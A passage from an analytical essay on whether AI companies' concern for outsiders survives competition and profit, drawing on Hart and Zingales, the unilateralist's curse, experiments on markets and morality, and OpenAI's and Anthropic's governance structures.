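A company can also become less concerned about outsiders without anyone changing their mind, if the people who care most are the first to leave. Hart and Zingales describe the same problem among investors. If people who object to a company sell their shares and the sale has any effect on the price, the shares end up with the owners who care least. Hart and Zingales therefore recommend that investors who care keep their shares and push for votes on company policy.

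A few resignations can let a company launch a model that its worried employees could have blocked by staying. Suppose 100 people work on a model, the company needs 80 of them to launch it, and 30 would refuse to help because they think the launch is too dangerous. Only 70 are willing, so the launch cannot go ahead. If 15 of the 30 resign and the company replaces them with people who have no objection, 85 are willing and the launch proceeds. The world has as many worried researchers as before, but too few of them still work at the company to stop the launch.

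Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter write that after Altman's return, the researchers who seemed most safety-minded eventually left to start ventures that could compete with the company. Recruitment can have the same effect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that people who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer to work for companies with higher pay and fewer rules, and investors who doubt them may prefer companies that promise higher returns.

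Losing a researcher with rare skills hurts a company more than losing a shareholder, because a seller of shares can nearly always find a buyer, while the researcher may take months to replace. Her departure may therefore lead the company to change its practices to keep others. Those who leave can also start or join a more careful company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Whether this makes the industry more careful overall depends on whether the new company influences the old one or only gives it another competitor.

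### Founders who cannot be outvoted and staff who can afford to refuse

One reply is that founders can keep control. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants a clean company could keep most of the votes through a special class of shares, and Anthropic has done this. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a single share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. A bidder who bought every share on the market would still lose the vote, so the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model would fail.

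Founder control is a good answer to the problem of dispersed shareholders, but it means that outsiders must rely on the founders staying concerned. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the company that holds the special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share loses its power. Founder control also does little about superstakeholders. A cloud company's power over its customer doesn't depend on votes, so it matters little that Anthropic's strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares.

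Another reply is that rich employees can afford to refuse. Hart and Zingales mention that morality may be a normal good, one that people buy more of as their income rises. They raise this to explain why shareholders who become poorer may care less about ethics, but it should also mean that people who become richer care more. An engineer who has sold $5 million of shares can turn down a project more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings.

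This reply has become stronger since the chapter appeared. The chapter's account of OpenAI concerned people whose wealth was mostly on paper and who had few chances to sell. After a company goes public, employees can sell their shares as soon as its restrictions allow, and once they have sold, a fall in the price threatens less of their wealth. Employees could also stop a dangerous launch with the leverage that helped bring back a chief executive, if enough of them wanted to.

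But employees who can afford to refuse may not want to, and wealth also makes it easier to quit. If the employees who worry most use their money to retire or start something else, public listing could speed up the loss of concerned staff instead of strengthening their position. The reply also does not apply to suppliers such as Amazon, which will not become so rich that it stops caring about its contract.

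### Telling lasting concern from concern that wears away

On both views, many developers care about outsiders now. The views differ on what will happen when caring becomes expensive, and they predict different behavior from companies and their staff.

| What happens | If concern lasts | If competition and money wear it down |
|---|---|---|
| A safety rule becomes costly to keep | The company keeps it, and some rivals adopt it | The company weakens it and points to its rivals |
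| Caution would lower the share price | Employees' opinions depend mostly on why they joined | Employees with the most unsold shares favor speed |
| Worried employees resign | The company changes its practices or hires people who share the worry | Less worried people replace them and safety work shrinks |
| Founders lose voting control | Policy changes little | The company moves toward profit more quickly |

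The second row would be the most informative, because it compares people at the same company who face the same danger but differ in how much money caution would cost them. It would also be the hardest to check, since companies do not publish what each employee owns. Even with that data, people who care less about risk may keep more of their shares, so it would help to compare the same employees before and after they sell.

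A company may slow down only while it is ahead whether or not competition has worn down its concern for others, because even a developer with moderate concern may be careful only when it trusts its rivals to be careful too. A company may also weaken a safety rule because it learned that the rule was unnecessary. Competition or money is a more likely reason if the company published no evidence that the rule was unnecessary before changing it, or if the old rule would have blocked a product that was about to launch.

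## The case that good intentions can make developers bolder

Even if competition and money never weaken a developer's concern for outsiders, he may still release a dangerous system, possibly because of that concern. In the decision rule from the first section, the weight he puts on outsiders multiplies both the harm and the good he might do them. The examples there set the good at zero, but people who build frontier AI usually expect it to be large.

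### When caring favors going ahead

In this example, the personally safe developer from before has no rival to act in his place. If one unit is everything he has to lose, his private gain is 0.02 and the expected harm to outsiders is 5 percent of 1 million, or 50,000. The table shows what going ahead is worth to him, depending on how much good he expects to do.

| Weight on outsiders | Expects no benefit to them | Expects 40,000 | Expects 100,000 |
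|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 in 10 million | 0 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −49.98 | −9.98 | 50.02 |

In the last column, the developer launches whatever weight he gives to strangers, and the more he cares about them, the more attractive he finds the launch. The developer in the bottom row finds it about 2,500 times as attractive as the selfish one does. The deciding factor is whether he puts the benefit above or below 50,000. If his estimate is wrong, caring more does not correct it but makes him act on it with more conviction.

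Estimates of AI's benefits can be sincere and very large. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. To someone who thinks this way, delay also harms people. But in the same essay he called building too fast "reckless" and asked the industry to slow down, so a person can expect large benefits and still favor slowing down.

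But the developer makes the estimate himself, and nobody can check it before the system exists. His income, shares and standing all depend on the work being worthwhile, which gives him a reason to estimate too high. Selection could produce the same result without any self-deception. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that startup founders tend to overestimate their chances, because people who expect to fail seldom start. It adds that some people already thought in 2015 that making superhuman AI safe might be very hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI.

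A developer can also credit himself with benefits that would arrive without him. If he is 90 percent sure that a rival would build the same system, he may cut the harm he attributes to himself from 50,000 to 5,000. But the rival would deliver most of the cures too, so he should also cut the benefit from 100,000 to 10,000. If he discounts only the harm, the good appears to be 20 times the harm instead of twice.

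### One optimist among several

Even if no developer inflates anything, a group of them can still cause a bad outcome. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the planet cools. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

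In their model, each actor estimates the value of a step and takes it if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the step is in fact harmful, each actor has some chance p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of N actors takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five well-meaning labs each have a 20 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. With ten labs it is 89 percent. A beneficial step would rarely be missed, because every lab would have to misjudge it. This calculation fits best where one lab can cause the harm alone and nobody can reverse it, as when a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download. It fits less well where a company can withdraw a harmful product, although Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of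 the problem remains.

The 67 percent figure assumes that the labs make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. AI companies hire from the same pool of people, who read the same research, so when one company misjudges a danger, others probably do too. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be 20 percent, the same as for a single lab. If they shared a judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 44 percent.

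Correlated mistakes offer little reassurance, though, because they also stop the labs from correcting one another. Five independent labs that acted only on a majority vote would take the harmful step about 6 percent of the time, but five labs that always made the same mistake would take it 20 percent of the time even with a vote. If the whole field leans toward optimism, the risk is higher than 20 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that with such a bias even a single actor may well do something very harmful.

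As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to ask, before acting, what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same step and declined. In one of their examples, steps are worth nothing on average, and their true values vary as much as actors' errors in estimating them. An actor with one peer should go ahead only if they estimate the step's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With three peers, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

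*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, including rational ones. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it without talking to each other. But they doubt that humans can do the calculation, so they also suggest voting or deferring to existing institutions.

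A vote among AI companies would have its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those still able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the means but didn't, because they thought acting was a bad idea. A researcher who decided in 2015 that frontier AI was too dangerous to build has no company today, and so would have no vote. Most of the people who might be harmed would have no vote either.

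*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the more basic objection that history seems to favor mavericks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the principle would have done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. The AI industry hardly needs that correction, since its investors pay people to go first.

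### Better us than them

In this model, a step has the same value whoever takes it. AI developers often disagree, saying that powerful AI will be safer if they build it than if someone else does. On their view, keeping a worse developer out of the lead is one of the benefits to outsiders in the decision rule.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that position to others. The document describes commercial success as central to the company's mission, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. Outsiders can't easily judge the bet, since a company that cared only about money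 would launch many of the same products.

OpenAI began with a similar mixture of fear and ambition. Shortly before he co-founded it, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If someone who believes that and cares about humanity builds it anyway, the most likely reason is that they expect to do it better than others would. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a more cynical view, arguing that researchers who now say "China will do it first" did not say so when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely believed it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei did better by that test in 2026, when he proposed coordination with China.

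Whether the argument is sound depends on what the careful developer's entry changes. Suppose only the first company to reach some dangerous capability can cause the catastrophe. A careless company with no competitor would have a 10 percent chance of causing it. A careful lab would have a 4 percent chance if it got there first, and it has an even chance of doing so. If the careless company behaves as before, the careful lab's entry cuts the total risk to 7 percent. But the competition may make the careless company hurry. If its chance of causing the catastrophe when it gets there first then rises above 16 percent, the total risk is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out.

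If each company's product instead adds a risk of its own, the careful lab's entry raises the total from 10 percent to 13.6 percent. To make up for that, the lab would have to influence its rival enough to cut the rival's risk from 10 percent to a little over 6. Many harms that would spare developers, such as unemployment or cyberattacks by customers, look more like this second case, because a careful product does not usually take the careless one off the market.

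Amodei accepts that burden. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says Anthropic set out to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not only its own. He thinks its record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes. But nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic, so we can't make the comparison that would settle the question. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It would be easier to hold him to that promise if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it.

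Any lab can also argue that it should join the race because it is the safest. If five labs join for this reason, at least four of them are wrong, and all five have made the race more crowded. This is a selection problem like the unilateralist's curse, except that the labs misjudge how safe they are compared with one another.

Developers with good intentions can also misjudge their rivals. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His reasoning was good if he was right about the Germans, but he couldn't check that when he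 had to decide.

### Whether a good record makes people careless

Good intentions might also make developers bolder by easing their consciences. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned it. On this theory, an AI company that publishes a lot of safety research might feel freer to rush a launch.

The research began with experiments by Monin and Miller in 2001. In one, participants chose the best of five job applicants. For some participants, the outstanding applicant was a white woman or a Black man, so choosing that person gave them evidence that they were not prejudiced. These participants were then more willing to say that a different job better suited a man or a white person. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect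 was close to zero on the race question and reversed on the gender question.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants and found a pattern that might explain the failures. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when other people could see what participants did, and essentially zero when nobody could. That suggests licensing happens because people feel their good reputation protects them, rather than because good deeds ease their consciences. But the comparison was between different experiments, so some other difference between them could be responsible. The absence of an audience would also explain why Xiao and colleagues found no effect on race, but not why they found a reversal on gender.

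AI executives act in front of an audience, so if moral licensing is real, they are susceptible to it. But the experiments concern donations, small lies and hiring choices, and Rotella and colleagues do not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. Moral licensing is therefore weak support for the claim that good intentions make developers bolder. The arithmetic of benefits and the unilateralist's curse support the claim much more strongly, and neither depends on licensing.

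### What altruists can do that the indifferent cannot

A developer who cares about outsiders can change his mind when the evidence changes. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 15 percent, so that the expected harm of 150,000 exceeds the benefit of 100,000. A developer who gives outsiders no weight still goes ahead, because nothing he cares about has changed, but anyone who gives them a weight above 4 in 10 million now stops.

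Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The Hugging Face attack helped change his mind, and because it hurt nobody, the evidence in this case came before the harm. An altruist has less chance to learn before a catastrophe if no smaller one comes first.

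Altruists are also better at keeping an agreement to stop. Indifferent companies may want such an agreement too, but in the earlier table of payoffs, a company that cares only about profit gains by breaking it while its rival keeps it. A company that cares about outsiders loses by doing this, so it has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts, even if nobody is checking.

Some rivals did respond to Amodei's call. Besides promising to admit outside evaluators, Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could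 keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not stop a system from escaping during testing.

An agreement that needs everyone is subject to the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five well-meaning labs each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a good agreement to be harmful, and any one of them can block it by staying out, it fails 67 percent of the time. Governments can block it too. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also insists that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies, so his willingness to stop depends on his estimate of a rival, as Rotblat's did.

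## How far concern for strangers reaches when harm pays

An altruist's willingness to stop depends on how much weight he gives to strangers, and so far that weight has been an invented number. Economists have measured something close to it by paying people to let harm happen to someone else. The participants are mostly students and online volunteers, and the sums are small. But they are in roughly the same position as a developer whose work risks harm to outsiders, since they profit, a third party loses, and nobody punishes them.

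### Money against a life

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Falk and Szech (2013, *Morals and Markets*) gave people in Bonn a choice between taking money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and housed the ones that participants spared. Participants first watched a video of mice dying from gas. Of the 124 who then decided alone, 45.9 percent took €10 and let the mouse die.

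Other participants bargained in pairs. If a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20, a mouse died. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers (72.2 percent) were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76 percent, and Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) reports that sellers there demanded about €5. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral values. If they are right, concern for others is less likely to survive in a competitive industry.

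In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), Breyer and Weimann argued that the results supported nearly the opposite conclusion. They considered the solitary choice more typical of markets, because someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone, much as the 124 people who decided alone did. They also noted that the pairs killed 47.7 percent of their mice, hardly more than the 45.9 percent that died when people decided alone.

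Falk and Szech answered the objection about the number of deaths with a calculation. If 45.9 percent of people will accept €10 to let a mouse die, and a death needs two such people, only 45.9% × 45.9%, or 21.1 percent, of the mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann replied that the two need not split the money equally. Somebody who wants €14 can still make a deal with somebody who will settle for €6. I suspect many commercial deals that harm outsiders work this way, with the partner who minds less accepting a smaller share to win over the one who minds more.

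A more damaging criticism was that the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. In Zurich, 404 students chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some decided alone and others bargained, in both cases either once or ten times. The table gives the share whose lowest acceptable price was 10 francs or less.

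| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market had no significant effect in either column, but repetition had a large effect. Bartling and colleagues claim only that neither experiment shows markets corrupting anyone, not that markets never do.

Repetition gave people more chances to lapse but did not make them steadily greedier, since behavior was stable on average from the first round to the tenth. Among the 98 who decided alone ten times, 41 named the same price in every round, and they were no greedier than people who decided once. The other 57 changed their price, and 27 of them asked for more than 10 francs in at least one round and accepted 10 or less in another.

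This matters for AI companies because they make release decisions repeatedly. A developer who resists temptation nine times in ten has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of giving in at least once in ten decisions, and a single lapse can cause irreversible harm. The experiment probably overstates the problem, though. Only one of the ten rounds counted, so each lapse had a 1 in 10 chance of harming the patient, and people may resist more often when every decision counts.

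In the same data, 39 of the 102 people who decided alone and once refused even 20 francs so that 60 would go to a patient they would never meet. If the operation is worth a hundred times its cost to the patient, they gave the patient's gain at least 1/300 of the weight they gave their own. In the decision rule, a weight of 4 in 10 million could stop the developer. Many people seem to care enough about one victim. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would care ten million times as much about ten million victims, or whether they would give up a fortune as readily as 20 francs.

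### Forty-five ways to test competition

For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams around the world to design their own tests of whether competition affects morality, because the result of any single experiment can depend on its design. They ran 45 of them online and randomly assigned 18,123 participants, about 400 to each design.

The designs varied widely. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at a tedious task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

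Pooling all their results, Huber and colleagues found that competition made moral behavior slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If you randomly picked one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved less morally about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

The differences between designs were larger than the effect itself. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition did harm, and one gave strong evidence that it did good. Huber and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen design could produce an effect from fairly large and negative (−0.48) to moderate and positive (0.31). The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher gave no clear evidence of any effect.

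An AI race is most like the designs in which behaving badly helps people win. Moral conduct affected the chance of winning in 26 of the 45 designs. The researchers found no strong evidence that competition had a larger effect in those designs, but they had too few designs to rule it out. They also note that participants competed with strangers online, which only weakly resembles a rivalry between companies whose leaders have known one another for years.

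According to The Conversation (2023), people who lost one team's number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. The team found this by looking through the data afterwards, and nobody had replicated it at the time, so I would not rely on it much. If it holds up, the main concern would be companies that have just fallen behind.

These results make it hard to argue that competition quickly makes decent people indifferent. But amoral drift can happen without that change. In Hart and Zingales's takeover model, the shareholders care about outsiders just as much after they sell as they did before. Competition can cause harm by changing how much people give up when they act on their concern, or by changing who makes the decisions. An experiment lasting a few minutes holds most of that fixed.

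### Someone else would do it anyway

Replacement reasoning is one such change, and experimenters have tested it directly. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The first trades gave the buyer and seller several euros to split, while later ones gave them only 60, then 40, then 20 cents.

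The three kinds of market differed in how easily one trader could replace another. In the first kind each person could make one trade, and in the second kind three, so a person who refused prevented some harm. In the third kind anyone could make all fifteen, so a refusal changed nothing as long as others were willing. The share of people who tried to make trades with tiny gains and comparatively large harm was 16 percent in the first kind, 32 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third. Total trading in the third was about what purely selfish people would have produced.

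A few ruthless traders did not cause this by themselves, though in principle they could have. When Ziegler and colleagues reran the third market with people whose concern for the vaccines was close to average, and told them so, the result was just as bad.

Most participants thought this trading was wrong. In a separate question, 841 of 1,022 people called it socially inappropriate to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to the charity. People in the third market disapproved of trading about as much as people in the other two, but traded anyway. This result is worrying because it means AI developers could sincerely express concern for others and still ignore that concern when they act.

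Whether this carries over to AI depends on how readily one company can replace another. Software is easy to copy, which makes the industry look like the third market. But a company short of computing power cannot immediately serve everyone its rival turns away, so a refusal prevents some harm, as in the first two markets.

Traders' decisions also depend on what they believe others will do. In a further test, Ziegler and colleagues showed some traders an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 others had been active at a given point, and showed other traders a session in which nobody had been. Those who expected others to be active traded more. So an executive who tells the world that powerful AI is coming regardless may be making it more likely, by giving every other developer an excuse to build it. A public refusal would have the opposite effect.

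Bartling and Özdemir got a more hopeful result. In an early draft, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people do not use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemns the selfish act, and use it more when no norm exists. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), Bartling had described people facing a clear norm as behaving as if they looked only at their own conduct, which is also the bridge engineer's attitude. In the published version of the 2017 draft, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir claim only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

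The two teams disagree, since most of Ziegler's participants recognized a norm and broke it. One possible reason is that Ziegler's traders watched other people trade round after round, and people are less likely to follow a norm when they can see that nobody else does. If so, a rule against releasing dangerous models would need visible compliance as well as general approval. AI developers have not yet approved such a rule, because they have not agreed on how dangerous is too dangerous.

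Danzer and Holzmann (2025, *Excuse My Behavior*) tested how the excuse that someone else might do the harm anyway affects ordinary purchases, using a representative sample of 2,414 Germans. People chose, for example, between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110 that emits far less carbon. One group also read that the flight would leave anyway and that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead." This group made more selfish choices, expected more selfishness from others, and put a lower price on the moral cost of their choice. The results are preliminary, and the experimenters paid out decisions for only a fifth of the participants, one decision each.

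Danzer and Holzmann gave another group an even more effective excuse, that the seat might stay empty if they did not take it, so refusing would be a waste. AI developers can easily make the same excuse, since a company has usually spent a great deal of money training a model by the time it discovers the model is dangerous. Deciding before training would avoid the excuse.

### Not finding out

People can also protect their conscience by not learning how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the standard experiment on this in 2007. When participants knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1, while taking $5 would give the stranger $5 as well, 74 percent took the $5. In another version, participants did not know which option helped the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent never clicked. When taking $6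 would in fact leave the stranger with $1, only 38 percent took the $5.

The samples totaled only a few dozen people, but as Ziegler and colleagues describe the later literature, the effect persists when people have to take active steps to stay ignorant. They also cite work by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which reminding people of the social norm did not reduce their demand for ignorance, and work by Exley in which people used uncertainty about what a charity achieves as an excuse for not giving. A norm against releasing harmful models may therefore do little if developers can avoid testing whether their models are harmful. A norm of testing models and publishing the results would address the problem more directly, as would the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

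Some people will give up money to make their responsibility unclear. Falk and Szech (2016) let each participant choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them in proportion to it. Someone who values the money more than the mouse should choose certain death, and someone who values the mouse more should choose zero. More than 30 percent chose something in between and gave up part of the money. Their response times and reported remorse suggest that most of them felt torn. The gamble presumably let them earn something while still thinking well of themselves.

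A company can offer the same comfort at no cost to anyone by spreading a decision over a committee, a safety team and a chief executive, so that no one seems to have made it. The evidence on groups is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues mention a study of committees that supports replacement reasoning and a study of voting that supports it only partly. Naming the person who signs off on a release would at least remove some of the ambiguity about who made the decision.

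### Who takes the job, and for how much

The experiments so far put people into a morally awkward position at random, whereas employees choose their jobs. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied people who could pick their work. According to Ziegler and colleagues' summary, they found that morally questionable tasks come to pay more and that people sort themselves into them, with those who mind the work least taking it.

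Suppose a company needs 20 engineers for a project that could harm outsiders. One hundred engineers could do the work, and the more the harm bothers them, the more extra pay they want. The least bothered wants 1 percent more, the next 2 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. The company can fill all 20 jobs by offering 20 percent extra, without hiring any of the 80 who care more. Even if everyone became twice as concerned, the extra pay needed would rise only to 40 percent, which a well-funded AI company could easily afford.

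If a company needs 90 of the 100 people with the necessary skill, it has to satisfy people with strong objections. Employees' concern therefore protects outsiders best when the skill is rare and the project is large. That may have been true of frontier AI for the past few years. It will be less true as AI systems take over more of the research, since a company that needs fewer people can choose the ones who object least.

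High pay is not good evidence that a job is immoral. AI researchers earn a lot mainly because few people can do the work and many companies want them. To detect extra pay for harmful work, you would have to compare similar engineers at the same company, some on projects that colleagues consider dangerous and others on harmless ones.

Customers show less concern for strangers in markets, but they still show some. Bartling, Weber and Yao found that Swiss consumers chose a fair product about 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually than in a market, and that both fair and unfair products stayed on sale. Some buyers would probably pay extra for AI from a careful company. But if the unfair product stays on sale, the outsiders it harms are not much better off.

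### Whether concern grows with the number of victims

The cases above involve one mouse, one patient or a few vaccines. The decision rule depended on whether concern adds up across victims, but the evidence suggests that concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims, a tendency psychologists call scope insensitivity.

In a classic survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups considered 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

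If concern for people followed that pattern, a hundred times as many victims would produce about 10 percent more concern. Suppose a developer's total concern for 100,000 victims is 0.3, on the scale from the earlier example, where it took 0.4 to stop him. His concern would be 0.33 for 10 million victims and 0.36 for a billion, so he would go ahead in every case.

The survey probably exaggerates how little people respond to the scale of harm. The answers were hypothetical, and even the largest number of birds was only about 2 percent of the population, so all three numbers may have seemed like the same minor problem. Many similar surveys find that people will pay more to prevent more damage, though usually not proportionally more.

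Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and the chance to donate to a charity that fights hunger. Those who read about one named girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the response to the girl. The potential victims of a future catastrophe are known only as statistics, so concern for them may be similarly weak.

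Ziegler and colleagues also point out, in discussing the vaccine markets, that if each additional harm bothers a person less than the last, someone who has already done harm has an advantage over a newcomer who has done none. An AI company whose products have already put many people out of work might find further layoffs easier to accept than a new company would.

A company can base its rules on the number of potential victims, so that a model that might kill 10 million people triggers stricter precautions than one that might kill 10,000, regardless of how executives feel about either. People who are used to thinking about expected deaths, including many in AI safety, may also be better than the average survey respondent at matching their concern to the number of victims. But someone still has to follow the rule when it becomes expensive, and their concern for 10 million victims may be only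 about as strong as their concern for 10,000.

### Daughters, and what executives keep from their own children

Family ties could help if having children made executives care about other people's children. The most cited evidence is a 2017 paper by Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu on the chief executives of some of the largest public companies in the United States. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9 percent higher on social responsibility ratings than the median company. The difference was largest for diversity but extended to the environment and the treatment of employees.

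A child's sex is close to random, so this is better evidence than a comparison of parents with childless people. But people with more children are more likely to have a daughter and may differ in other ways. Cronqvist and Yu partly addressed this problem by looking at first-born children and at companies that changed their chief executive.

I am still cautious about the result. Ebonya Washington reported a similar effect among politicians in 2008, finding that members of Congress with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights, but researchers who studied later Congresses found no such effect. Companies also earn credit in social responsibility ratings for policies and programs, many of which cost little compared with delaying a major product.

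For AI developers, the pattern of the effect matters more than its size. It was strongest on diversity, an issue a daughter would probably face in her own career. The simplest explanation is that a father comes to understand problems his child will have. If so, the effect gives little reason to expect him to care more about harm in distant countries, which his daughter will not face.

There is also some evidence that executives protect their own children from a product instead of changing it. In 2010, the year the iPad went on sale, the journalist Nick Bilton asked Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, whether his children loved it. Jobs said they had not used it, and that he and his wife limited how much technology their children used at home. Apple went on selling iPads to families and schools.

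Jobs's limits on his children's tablet use don't show that he thought tablets were seriously harmful. He may simply have believed that every parent should set limits, as a baker might limit his children's cake. He also had no proof that tablets harmed children. And we can't infer from one well-known anecdote how many executives do the same, because journalists are unlikely to write about the ones whose children use the product freely.

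The anecdote does illustrate how easily parents can protect their own children. If Jobs thought that too much screen time was bad for children, a rule at home solved the problem for his family and cost Apple nothing, whereas redesigning the product or refusing to sell it to children would have cost a great deal. An AI executive worried about his children's job prospects can leave them shares, and one worried about manipulative chatbots can keep them from using chatbots. Love for his children gives him a reason to do these things, but once he has done them, that love gives him less reason to protect other people's children.

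## Charters, trusts and giving pledges, and who can enforce them

A founder who cares about strangers may stop caring or leave the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to make that concern last by writing it into charters, trusts and pledges. Such a document protects outsiders only if someone has the right to enforce it and a reason to do so even when enforcement is expensive. Outsiders rarely have that right themselves.

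### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on profits

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit, and declared in it that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

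The promise would solve the problem in the earlier game between two companies, because a company that helps the leader has no need to cut corners to catch up. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough, and it would lose its market if it decided that one did. No rival or member of the public can force it to decide. NPR reported that in November 2026 Altman described the competition between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. The promise was meant for this situation, yet OpenAI is still competing. It may sincerely doubt that any rival qualifies, and the criteria are too loose for anyone to prove it wrong.

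OpenAI added the profit cap in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to raise money that donations could not supply. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The cap did little to discourage haste before returns reached that limit. It mainly addressed one kind of harm to outsiders, the concentration of AGI's profits in a few hands.

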